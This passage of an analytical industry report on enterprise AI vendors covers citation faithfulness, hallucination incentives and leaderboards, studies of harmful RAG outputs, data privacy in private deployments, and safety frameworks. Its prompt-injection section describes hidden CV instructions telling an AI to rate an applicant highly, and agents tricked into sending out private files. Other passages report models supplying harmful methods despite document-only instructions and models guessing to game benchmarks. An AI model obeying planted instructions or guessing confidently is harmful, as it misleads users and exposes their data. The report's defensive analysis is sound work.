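The model repeated the original phrase in 63% to 70% of the reruns, and these rates appear to cover only the cases with a citation. The random group, for instance, had 116 citations in 936 cases. The paper's abstract reports unfaithfulness in up to 57% of citations, which is misleading because the 57% is a share of deliberately altered passages, and a normal collection contains few of those.

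Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-rationalisation is probably common, but their evidence more strongly supports the simpler claim that matching words make a passage more likely to be cited. The difference between 12% and 57% also suggests that Command R+ did more than match words, since it mostly ignored the phrase in a random passage. It may have treated a passage about penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" as weak support. Wallat and colleagues tested only one model, in a compressed version, and acknowledge that proving where an answer came from would require examining the model's internal states.

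Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who checks sources quickly. Someone who opens the cited document and searches for "Emperor penguin" will find the phrase and may move on, even though the passage does not support the claim. Real documents contain many such isolated phrases in headings, indexes and lists of related topics, so checking a citation properly means reading the surrounding text.

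Wallat and colleagues suggest another condition for faithful citations, which a customer could easily test. If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its answer or rely on other evidence. A company could change the meal figure in a test copy of its travel policy from €60 to €45 and ask about meals again. If the assistant still answered "€60" and no other document supported that figure, its answer would not be coming from the policy.

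### Why models guess

Retrieval would matter less if models declined to answer whenever they lacked the facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why they often don't, in an argument that covers the first stage of training and how developers score the result. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

The first part compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take a large set of plausible statements, half of them true examples from the training text and half random errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this set. It counts a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that classifies badly must also write falsehoods:

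generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. δ is a measure of how badly calibrated the model is, and the first stage of training tends to make it small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small too, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the model has never encountered someone's birthday, it has no pattern to go on, and its classifier will do little better than chance.

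If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many others the text left out. The proof assumes training text with no errors, so better data alone would not solve the problem.

Hallucination is still avoidable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Later training could teach language models to do the same, and the second part of the argument is about why it only partly succeeds.

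Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average and declining to answer scores zero, so guessing always gives a higher average score. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave only partial credit.

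The remedy is to subtract L points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is more than zero only when

p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. This is the same rule given earlier for when an assistant should refuse, with points instead of euros.

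Adding search does not remove the incentive to guess. In the earlier example, the search missed the passage for 100 questions out of 1,000. A system that declines all 100 gives 838 right answers and 62 wrong ones. A system that guesses on them and gets 20 right would score two points higher on accuracy, at 86%, so an ordinary leaderboard would rank it first. But it would also give 142 wrong answers, more than twice as many.

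*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version, adds an experiment in which four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answered 4,326 short factual questions. In one condition, each model wrote two independent answers and compared them, and the program declined to answer if they disagreed. This reduced errors for every model but also reduced accuracy, so a developer seeking the best score on the standard test would have left this step out.

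The researchers then stated the scoring rule, including the penalty for a wrong answer, in the question itself. With this change, the method with two answers scored higher than the plain one for all four models at every penalty. With the plain method, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 and would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that a model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it answered, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

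That experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from developers responding to it. Blaming shared benchmarks is also convenient for a large developer, since it draws attention away from the fact that OpenAI and its competitors choose which scores to pursue. Cohere's test with unanswerable questions is a small example of scoring that penalizes guessing.

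### Leaderboards and the models that grade them

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs the best-known public comparison of faithfulness. Each model summarises a set of documents, and a smaller model called HHEM estimates whether each document supports its summary. Vectara has tracked models this way since 2023, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* by Tamber, Bao and colleagues.

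A copy of an older edition, kept by Ecosyste.ms, includes models from all three companies. They are close together on a long list, next to models from much larger developers:

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Alibaba | 4.4% |
| Command A | Cohere | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 4.5% |
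| Jamba 1.6 Mini | AI21 Labs | 4.6% |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 4.6% |

These differences are too small to rank the models. Even with 1,000 documents, chance alone could move a rate of 4.5% by more than a percentage point either way. The summaries also averaged 77 words for Command A and 116 for Claude Sonnet 4, so Claude Sonnet 4 had more chances to make errors.

Qwen3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.1, so staying close to a short text evidently takes little general ability. That helps the three companies, which can match the largest laboratories on this task with smaller budgets. But Cohere's years of work on grounding gave it no visible lead on this test of faithfulness.

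Vectara has since replaced this test with a larger and harder one, designed to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the new rates can't be compared with the old ones. AI CERTS's *Generative AI Hallucination Tracker Reaches New Milestone* reports that the new test uses about 7,700 long articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6%, compared with 3.3% for its much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Gemini 3 Pro may have added true information that was not in the articles, which counts as hallucination on a test of faithfulness. Whatever the reason, customers can't assume that a newer or larger model will stay closer to the documents.

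All these rates depend on an automated judge, and judges make two kinds of mistake. They miss some unsupported statements and flag some supported ones. If a model's true hallucination rate is r, and the judge catches a share c of hallucinations and wrongly flags a share f of faithful summaries, the published rate will be

c × r + f × (1 − r)

In a hypothetical example, a judge catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 3% of faithful summaries. A model with a true hallucination rate of 2% would have a published rate of 4.5%, and one with a true rate of 4% would have a published rate of 6.1%. The first model hallucinates half as often, but its published rate is only about a quarter lower, and two thirds of its summaries flagged as hallucinated are faithful. Such errors can largely hide differences between good models. Tamber and colleagues cite the limits of automated hallucination detection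 as a reason for their newer work on judging.

Google's FACTS Grounding test combines the scores of several judges to limit another bias. A judge may give higher scores to models from its own family, a risk noted in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The judges first check whether a response properly addresses the request and then whether the document fully supports the response. Without the first check, a model could score well with a single safe but unhelpful sentence. Google DeepMind (2025) used an updated version of this test, along with three others, to compare 15 leading models.

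Several judges can still be prone to the same error, such as accepting a confident paraphrase that omits an exception. The tests also tend to be simpler than real use. *HalluHard*, a benchmark built on longer conversations, remains difficult for leading models even with web search. Its judge reads the full text of cited sources, including PDFs, which is closer to how a careful reader would check them.

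### Harmful answers from harmless documents

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a study from the financial data company Bloomberg, tested whether a system that answers from a trusted collection is less likely to produce dangerous material. It used eleven models and 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered each question once without documents and once with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that a keyword search ranked highest. An automated judge, Llama Guard 2, classified the answers.

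Eight of the eleven models gave markedly more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, went from 0.3% to 9.2%. Few of the retrieved paragraphs were to blame. Two automated judges found harmful answers in only 5.3% of the sets of five, so An and colleagues could compare safe sets with unsafe ones. These are the shares of unsafe answers for six of the models:

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
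|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Unsafe documents made unsafe answers much more likely, but they were so rare that most unsafe answers, 82% for Llama 3 8B, followed safe documents. The two Mistral models were among the least safe in the study, both with and without documents.

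An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. Sometimes a model turned harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases, the model added dangerous details from its own training, although it had been told to use only the documents. Developers do most safety training on plain questions, so the habit of refusing may not carry over to requests to summarise sources. Even one document could change a model's behaviour, and more documents tended to make it worse.

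Gemma seemed to be an exception, but it refused 22% of ordinary, harmless questions in a separate test. It appeared safe partly because it was bad at using documents.

The 16 "unsafe" categories include malware, but also tailored financial advice and the unauthorised practice of law, which a bank or a law firm might want its own assistant to attempt. The instructions also differed between the two conditions, so some of the increase may come from telling a model to answer from documents rather than from the documents themselves.

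*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), a newer study, separates the possible causes more cleanly by controlling which documents the models receive instead of leaving that to a search program. The researchers asked five open models 346 harmful questions with answers on Wikipedia, using one of four inputs: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or unrelated documents. The table shows the share of harmful questions that each model answered correctly.

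| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic only | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B (Mistral) | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |

Mistral's model was the most likely to repeat a harmful answer found in the documents. Some of its answers began with a note that they were for educational purposes only and then went into detail, much as the Pixtral models' answers had in Enkrypt AI's test.

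Documents that were merely on the same topic had less effect than the Bloomberg results would suggest. When responses were judged by harmfulness instead of correctness, the rate of harmful responses from Gemma, Llama and Ministral returned to roughly its usual level or below, and Phi's rose slightly. Only Qwen became much more harmful. In one case, it refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents. When it was given related documents, its response stated that they lacked the answer and then gave a method from its training.

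The two studies differ enough that both could be right. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked for specific facts, which a model often couldn't provide without the right page. Many of the Bloomberg questions may have allowed a general answer that any model could produce without documents. Some paragraphs that the Bloomberg judges rated safe may also have contained useful material. The firmest shared result is that a model's safety record without documents is a poor guide to how often it will give harmful answers with them.

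The models looked safest when given unrelated documents, mainly because they replied that the documents lacked the information. A model that declines for this reason may well answer once somebody adds a document that contains it. That is a weak form of safety, and counting refusals would not distinguish it from refusing regardless of what the documents contain.

Automated judges are a problem here too. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared three of them using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

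κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two pairs of judges had a kappa of about 0.47. Given how often they flagged answers, that means they agreed about 85% of the time, largely because most answers were plainly harmless. Of the answers that at least one judge in such a pair flagged, both flagged only about 40%. On questions about fraud and scams, one judge flagged 16% of answers and another 0.2%. An exact rate of unsafe output therefore depends heavily on the choice of judges, although the study's requirement of two votes out of three helps, and the broad pattern was the same whichever judge it used.

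The information in both studies came from Wikipedia or was already in the models, so a single answer adds little danger. The files of a chemical company or a hospital laboratory could be another matter. Whoever builds a search system over such files makes them easier to use for every purpose, and the three rates that give 84% for an ordinary question apply to a harmful one as well. The chance that a malicious employee gets a correct answer is roughly

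P(model agrees to answer) × P(found) × P(faithful) × P(true)

Work on reliability raises the last three terms. The legal tools' advantage over GPT-4 suggests that it reduces ordinary errors, and citations let a patient reader find some of the remaining ones, although none of these studies measured how often readers do. Only the first term protects against misuse, and adding documents appears to have raised that term too for many of the models that An and colleagues tested. Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore recommend curating the document collection and filtering questions, retrieved passages and answers. A customer could use a classifier such as Mistral's Shieldstral for some of this, but would have to run it as a separate safeguard, because better grounding does not provide this protection.

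## Private deployment and data privacy

In much of what Cohere and Mistral sell, the vendor can't read users' questions or the assistant's answers, so it can't filter them. For many customers, this privacy is the main attraction. A bank that grounds answers in its own files sends the model pieces of those files with every question, so where the model runs determines who else could read them.

### From the vendor's servers to the customer's

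Cohere's *Deployment Options* lists four ways to run its models: on Cohere's shared platform, through a cloud company's AI service such as Amazon Bedrock, in the customer's private area of a cloud, or on the customer's own machines. Cohere has since added Model Vault, where it runs the models on servers reserved for one customer. Mistral AI's *Is le Chat Enterprise only SaaS* describes three versions of its business assistant: one on shared servers, one in a dedicated cloud area that Mistral manages, and one that the customer hosts.

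This table shows who has the technical means to read the text, whatever their contracts allow them to do with it.

| Where the model runs | Who could read prompts, passages and answers | Who could stop the service |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's shared platform | Customer, vendor, any cloud company the vendor rents from | Vendor, cloud company |
| Cloud company's AI service | Customer, cloud company | Cloud company |
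| Dedicated servers run by the vendor | Customer, vendor, cloud company | Vendor, cloud company |
| Cohere's encrypted version of Model Vault | Customer | Cohere, cloud company |
| Customer's private area of a cloud | Customer, cloud company | Cloud company |
| Customer's own servers | Customer | Customer |

A server normally holds text in readable form while the model processes it. Cohere's *Security Model* warns that, without special hardware protection, the cloud company supplying the machines can read anything in their memory. A "private cloud" keeps text from Cohere and other customers, but Amazon or Microsoft could still access it.

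On the shared platform, Cohere deletes prompts and answers after 30 days, according to its *Enterprise Data Commitments*. It can keep them longer if the law or a contract requires it, or if it flags them as possible misuse, and its staff may read the flagged text. Customers can opt out of having their text used for training. If they don't, Cohere removes common types of personal information before training on it. For private deployments and cloud companies' services, Cohere receives no prompts or answers, though it may receive usage data, such as how often people use a feature.

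Mistral also keeps text sent through its API for 30 days to monitor abuse, according to Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025). It does not train on text from the paid API or from the team and enterprise versions of its assistant. But under Mistral AI's *Data Processing Addendum*, if someone clicks "thumbs up" or "thumbs down" on an answer, Mistral will use the feedback, the question and the answer for training or research. An employee who clicks "thumbs down" on a bad summary of a confidential contract may therefore be letting Mistral use part of the contract for those purposes.

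Both companies offer zero data retention, meaning the vendor stores no text after answering, but customers of the shared services need approval for it. Mistral's version covers only requests that need no storage. According to Mistral AI's *Zero data retention*, this excludes document libraries, uploaded files, agents and chat, the features a customer would naturally use for grounded answers. A customer who wants both grounded answers and zero retention has to store and search the documents itself and send Mistral only the selected passages.

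### Servers that Cohere runs but cannot read

Cohere's *Introducing Model Vault* (2026) presents the product as offering the isolation of self-hosting without the maintenance. Zero retention is on by default, and customers can choose servers in the United States, the European Union or Canada. *Model Vault Overview* describes the infrastructure as not shared with other customers, but *Standard Vault Overview* lists some shared components, including the underlying machines' processors and memory. Part of the standard version's isolation therefore comes from software separating customers on the same hardware.

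The encrypted version is meant to prevent even Cohere from reading the customer's text. Before sending a question, the customer's software requests evidence of what the server is running. The server returns measurements (digital fingerprints) of its firmware, operating system and model-serving program, backed by keys built into the Intel and Nvidia hardware. An Intel service compares the measurements with the expected values. If they match, the customer's software encrypts the question with a key that the server generated inside a protected area of the hardware. The server decrypts the question only in that area and encrypts the answer before it leaves. Cohere can still see which model the customer called and the timing and size of the messages.

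This also changes what a court could get. Cohere says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* that it would have no readable text to hand over, since it stores none and never holds the keys. An order to change the software would be harder to resist. A new version has new fingerprints, and Cohere's build process registers them as approved, so a version built to leak text would presumably pass the check. Cohere publishes most of the code, and an outsider who read it could discover the change.

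Cohere lists the encrypted version as a beta, available so far only in the United States, which is a problem for a European ministry worried about American legal orders. Encryption also offers no protection against a cut-off like the one that hit Anthropic's customers in June 2026, because the company that operates the servers can still shut them down.

### What the customer's own servers protect

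Running the model in-house deals with more of these worries. Cohere's *Introducing North* (2025) says the platform needs as few as two GPUs and can run on a network with no outside connection. Cohere would then hold none of the customer's text, so a break-in at Cohere would not expose it and a foreign court could not obtain it from Cohere. If the vendor failed or a government ordered it to stop serving the customer, an installed copy could keep running, at least until the licence ended.

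A company that runs the language model in-house may still store its documents elsewhere. Cohere's North connects to services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, and a company that keeps its files there has already given an American cloud company access to them. Moving the model in-house removes only one of the outside parties with access to the data. The customer also has to secure the servers, and a regional hospital may well be worse at this than Cohere.

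### Permissions have to follow the text

Keeping a company's data from outsiders doesn't stop employees from seeing documents they aren't allowed to open. Suppose HR has a draft plan for redundancies in Lyon, in a folder that only five people can open. An engineer in Lyon who isn't one of them asks the company's assistant whether the office is hiring. A search that ranks by relevance alone puts the plan first, because it is the most relevant document in the company. The model then summarises it faithfully, and the citation shows the engineer a copy.

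The problem starts with indexing, because the software that prepares files for search often uses an account that can read everything. It copies the text into chunks and vectors but leaves out the folder's access list unless a developer attaches it to each chunk. DataRobot's *Introducing ACL Hydration* describes a product that carries these permissions into the index and enforces them with every query. Sphere, another software company, says the assistant should inherit the user's permissions instead of the system's.

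The search should return the best matches among the chunks that the user is allowed to read. A simpler design finds the best matches in the whole collection and then removes any that the user isn't allowed to read. This is safe if the removal happens before the model receives the text, but it makes the answers worse. Suppose an employee is allowed to read 10% of the chunks, and permission is unrelated to relevance. On average, the filter will leave only two of the top 20 matches, and about 12% of the time it will leave none (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The assistant may then reply that it found nothing, even if the 25th match contains the answer and the employee is allowed to read it.

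Copied permissions also go out of date. If the index updates them every night, someone who loses access to a folder in the morning can keep asking about its contents all day. Checking permissions in the original system for every question avoids this but slows down the answer.

North connects to the customer's identity management system, and Cohere says that only authorised users can reach particular agents, tools and sensitive data sources. The Lyon plan is one folder within a data source, so a buyer should test whether North can also restrict access to individual folders. Even if North enforces every permission correctly, it can still expose files whose permissions were set wrongly. For example, a salary spreadsheet saved in a folder open to all staff may go unnoticed for years, until an employee asks about pay and the assistant retrieves it.

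### Documents that give orders

People who are allowed to read a document usually didn't write it, and the writer may be hostile. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security managers, describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI agent reads, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. For example, a job applicant could add a line to a CV, in white text on a white page, telling any AI system to rate the applicant highly.

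This works because the model receives the developer's instructions, the question and the retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens. Developers label the passages as documents and train the model to treat them as source material, but the labels are only more text. A passage affects the probability of every word that follows, whether it contains a fact or a command.

Grounding therefore creates its own security problem, because a model that answered only from its training would not have read the CV. Citations help little, because the model could cite the applicant's real qualifications accurately and still give them far too much weight.

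An agent can do more damage, particularly if it can read private files, read text from strangers and send messages out. An attacker can then steal files by planting a single document that instructs the agent to send them. Removing any one of the three abilities blocks this kind of theft. An isolated network, for example, stops an agent from emailing files to an outsider, but an applicant who hides instructions in an application could still get an undeserved rating. Permissions also limit the damage. An agent that has only its user's rights can't reveal what that user can't open, so a chief executive's assistant is a much better target than a trainee's.

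Cohere's announcement for North describes rules that restrict agents to authorised actions and require a person's approval for critical ones. BetaKit's *Cohere pitches security and productivity with general release of North* gives the example of a pop-up that appears before an agent sends an email. The pop-up works only if people read it, and an employee who has approved forty ordinary emails today will probably skim the next one. Cohere also attacks the system in its own tests, but the announcement doesn't give the share of attacks that succeeded.

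Mistral's self-hosting contract leaves much of the data risk with the customer. Mistral AI (2026) accepts no responsibility for outside services that a customer connects to its products, including any data loss that results.

### AISLE and Cohere's first security chief

Customers with private deployments also have to install their own security fixes. According to Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview*, they are responsible for managing the infrastructure, with Cohere's guidance. Cohere can fix a flaw on its shared platform for everyone at once, but a hospital with an isolated copy stays exposed until its staff install the update. Finding flaws before release is therefore especially valuable to these customers.

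AISLE, a company based in San Francisco and Prague, builds AI systems that find and repair weaknesses in software. Cohere signed a letter of intent to buy it in October 2026 without immediately revealing the price, as Deschamps (2026) reports in *AI firm Cohere to buy cybersecurity company Aisle*. Cohere announced on November 13 that it had completed the purchase, and Nichols (2026) also reports the completion in *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues*. In the same announcement, Cohere counts the Aleph Alpha merger among four deals completed this year, but the link it gives for the merger leads to September's news of the signed agreement. The wording may be loose, so the announcement is weak evidence that the merger has closed.

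AISLE's three founders all took senior posts at Cohere. Ondrej Vlcek runs a new cybersecurity business, Cohere Cyber. Jaya Baloo became Cohere's first chief information security officer, though the company already had a security team and recognised security certifications before she arrived. Stanislav Fort leads research on AI security and has joined the group that trains Cohere's models. His appointment seems the most likely of the three to make the models better at resisting hostile instructions.

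### When the vendor cannot see misuse

Better security keeps attackers out of a deployment, but it doesn't let Cohere see what a legitimate customer does with the model. On the shared platform, Cohere can investigate suspicious prompts. It acknowledges that it cannot monitor misuse "in the same way" with zero retention, so it offers that option only to enterprise customers who make extra commitments about their use. Mistral stops monitoring its API for abuse once zero retention is active. When a model runs on a customer's own servers, neither company receives any text to monitor.

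Mistral's rules also depend on how its products are deployed. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) forbids weapons development and fraud, among other things, and Mistral can enforce it by closing accounts. But the policy does not apply to open models or to products that run on a customer's or partner's infrastructure. The *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, shows no substantive change to this scope in September. Self-hosting customers must still obey the law, and Mistral's separate terms extend the policy to self-hosted audio products, where voice cloning is a concern.

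Mistral's self-hosting terms require customers whose subscriptions limit usage to report their usage every quarter. Mistral can audit a customer once a year, with ten business days' notice and access to the customer's premises and computer systems. Customers must also report immediately if someone gains unauthorised access to the products or their weights. These clauses mainly protect Mistral's revenue and property. They don't require a customer to report that an employee used the model to plan an attack, or that the model gave patients dangerous advice, although other terms or the law might. Adding serious incidents to the quarterly reports that some customers already send would be a small change.

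Cohere can switch off a customer's server in the encrypted Model Vault, but unlike most hosts, it can't read anything that would show a reason to. It would have to rely on an outside tip or on traffic patterns, which reveal little about what someone is asking. If a customer hosts the model itself, a tip would give Cohere or Mistral only grounds for legal action, which is slow.

The vendor also loses the ability to compare customers. Suppose a fault causes one dangerous answer in 100,000, and 300 companies each generate 20,000 answers a month. Each company will get such an answer about once every five months and will probably treat it as a fluke. A vendor with access to all the text could find 60 cases in the first month. It could also detect an attacker who spreads requests across several customers' systems so that no single company notices a pattern.

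Sacra's *Cohere Private Deployments Shift Capex* estimates that about 85% of Cohere's revenue comes from private deployments. If that is roughly right, the monitoring on Cohere's shared platform covers a small part of what customers pay for.

Some hosted services instead retain customers' prompts and responses. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, the company logs every prompt and response for certain outside models that it designates "Advanced AI". It keeps these logs for up to 30 days, solely to monitor abuse, and customers may not be able to opt out with some features. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring businesses that use Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their conversations for 30 days. It later planned to let companies with zero-retention policies keep the data on their own servers or with particular cloud companies.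 OpenAI promises approved businesses zero retention even for its most capable models. The larger developers evidently disagree about how much privacy to give up for monitoring.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, regards such retention as a threat to customers. Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, reports a July LinkedIn post in which Mensch argued that closed providers gain "immense leverage" over businesses. Mensch wrote that providers see and learn from the internal information companies connect to models, and have a history of targeting their most successful customers. Stan points out that Mensch offered no evidence that providers use customers' information to choose whom to compete with, and that the argument is also a pitch for Mistral's products.

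The weaker version of the argument is sound. A provider can use the same logs to detect an attack or learn a customer's plans, and outsiders can't easily check a promise to use them only for safety. But Mistral's hosted service also keeps text for 30 days, so the argument supports self-hosting more than it supports Mistral. Self-hosting still leaves the vendor some leverage, because a company that has built hundreds of agents around one vendor's software will find it expensive to leave.

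The usual reply to the worry about misuse is that customers can do the monitoring themselves. They can often do it better than the vendor. A bank knows which employee asked a question and whether that person had a reason to ask it, and it can discipline the employee, while Cohere would see only the text. Cohere's *AI for business that turns complexity into clarity* says North connects to customers' existing monitoring systems. Buyers should check what those systems will receive, because the logs that Cohere described at North's launch record changes to settings, permissions and resources. Such a log would show who gave an agent access to payroll files, but not necessarily what anyone asked the agent.

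This reply is strong when the danger is a rogue employee at a well-run bank, but it is weak for a small firm with no security staff and fails when the customer is the one misusing the model. A customer that discovers an embarrassing failure also has good reason to keep quiet about it. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. A malicious customer can do little harm with an assistant that summarises HR policies, but much more with a model that can find and exploit software flaws, especially if open weights let the customer remove its refusals.

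Vendors could recover some of what they lose without reading customers' text. A classifier such as Shieldstral could run inside the customer's network and send the vendor only a monthly count of flagged requests in each category. A sudden rise across many customers would reveal a common fault or a widespread attack. A dishonest customer could switch the classifier off or falsify the count, so the scheme would help mainly with accidents and with attacks on honest customers.

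## Safety frameworks: Cohere's text, its score and the other two companies

A developer that can't see how customers use its models has to do most of its safety work before release. A frontier safety framework describes that work in advance. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Cohere has published a framework. Mistral promised one but does not appear to have published it, and AI21 did not promise one.

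### What companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list that the UK government released that day includes Cohere and Mistral but not AI21.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The company would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate precautions, explain how it chose them and give examples. It would check how close its models were to the thresholds. If it could not keep a model's risks below them, it would not develop or release the model.

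The promises apply only to "frontier AI", which the text defines as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Cohere and Mistral both signed, although neither has led the field, and Cohere put the words "Frontier Model" in the title of its framework. Read literally, the definition covers only a few developers at a time, so a signatory whose models trail the leaders could claim that the promises don't apply to it. That reading would make both companies' signatures almost meaningless.

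A few more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. Twelve have published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral among six that had not done so by late 2025. The remaining two, IBM and Samsung, published other kinds of documents.

### The risks that Cohere counts

Cohere released version 1.0 of its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework on February 11, 2025, the last day of the Paris summit. In the announcement, Cohere (2025) wrote that it was "not focused on speculative risks" but on practical problems that businesses and governments face today. It also promised to update the framework. As of early December 2026, no later version appears to be public, although Cohere has since released several models, including Command A+.

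Cohere's framework has five parts: identifying risks, reducing them, checking that the reductions work, transparency, and support for outside research. Cohere applies three principles throughout. It deals with risks already measured or observed, it judges them in the setting where a customer will use the model, and it manages safety and security together.

Cohere divides the risks from a model's abilities into malicious use, such as generating material for cybercrime, and harmful output in ordinary use, including answers that are "inaccurate in a way that has a harmful impact". Its official safety document thus treats reliability as part of safety, listing damaging hallucinations alongside cybercrime. Cohere also uses public catalogues of known attacks to look for threats to its own systems, such as model theft or prompt injection.

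It then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be in a business setting. The framework gives four illustrations:

| Harm | Setting | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcome | Summarising CVs for hiring managers | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | A writing assistant that someone asks for such stories | Low | Very high |
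| Malware | Someone asks a model for code to use in a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

The two low ratings depend on the controls that employers usually place on their own systems. That is reasonable for a bank's internal assistant, because an employee who asks it for malware can expect to lose their job. It is much less reasonable for a model that anyone can download, such as Command A+, whose weights Cohere publishes, because a criminal can run a copy without any employer's controls. Cohere acknowledges that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot, but it doesn't assess that risk or the risk from published weights.

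### Safety modes and other protections

Cohere aims for its models to avoid harmful output in every language its customers use, keep to the limits a customer has chosen, and not refuse harmless requests. Needless refusals can harm people as well as inconvenience them. For example, if a model refused more often to summarise CVs that weren't in English, the applicants who sent them would be at a disadvantage.

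Customers choose those limits through safety modes. In "contextual" mode, a model can discuss violent historical events with a teacher or journalist. "Strict" mode rules out profanity, explicit content and violence, which might suit a company that gives the assistant to its whole workforce. The modes are useful for controlling what employees read, but they offer little protection against catastrophic misuse, because the customer chooses the mode and a request for help with an attack needn't contain anything violent or explicit.

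The security measures are more detailed. Cohere restricts staff access to its systems, with tighter limits for the weights of unreleased models. It pays outsiders who find flaws, and an independent company tries to break into the software package before each major release. Cohere also turns some findings into permanent tests. For example, its testers looked for cases where rewording safety instructions made a model stop following them, and Cohere built an evaluation from the results and ran it on later models.

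### When Cohere considers a model ready

Near the end of development, the Cohere team that builds the models runs final performance and safety tests. The chief executive has delegated the final decision on release to the chief scientist. Cohere's "bright line" for release is that a new model shows "no significant regressions" from earlier versions.

This is a sensible rule for software quality, and it stops a company from giving up safety for speed in a single release. But it sets no fixed minimum for safety. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and the test can't reliably detect a drop of less than two points. If Cohere compared each model only with the one before, the refusal rate could fall to about 85% over five releases without any of them failing.

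A greater weakness is that the rule treats a rise in ability as good news. The harm from malicious requests depends on more than how often a model refuses:

working attacks = malicious requests × share the model accepts × share of its answers that work

Suppose that criminals send 100,000 requests for attack code. The old model accepts 5% of them, and 2% of its code works, so the criminals get 100 working attacks. The new model accepts 4%, but half of its code works, so they get 2,000. The new model refuses more requests and easily passes the bright line, yet it enables 20 times as many attacks. These numbers are invented, but any model that improves much faster at coding than at refusing will show the same pattern.

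A capability threshold of the kind Cohere promised in Seoul would catch this. Cohere discusses such thresholds in the framework and explains why it does not use them. It says people have "speculated" that the severe risks other companies plan for, such as radiological and nuclear weapons, biological risk, autonomy and self-replication, would arise at certain levels of ability. It argues that research on the likelihood of these risks often lacks a clear account of how the harm would happen. Its main example is biological weapons, where it objects that existing studies cover access to information but not the later steps of making and using a weapon, and don't systematically compare a language model with the internet.

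Cohere's framework treats cyberattacks differently, since malware is one of the four harms it illustrates. But Cohere treats malware as content a model might produce on request. The framework has no test for whether a model could plan and carry out an attack by itself, and no measures for a model that acts against its developers' intentions.

### How SaferAI arrived at 8%

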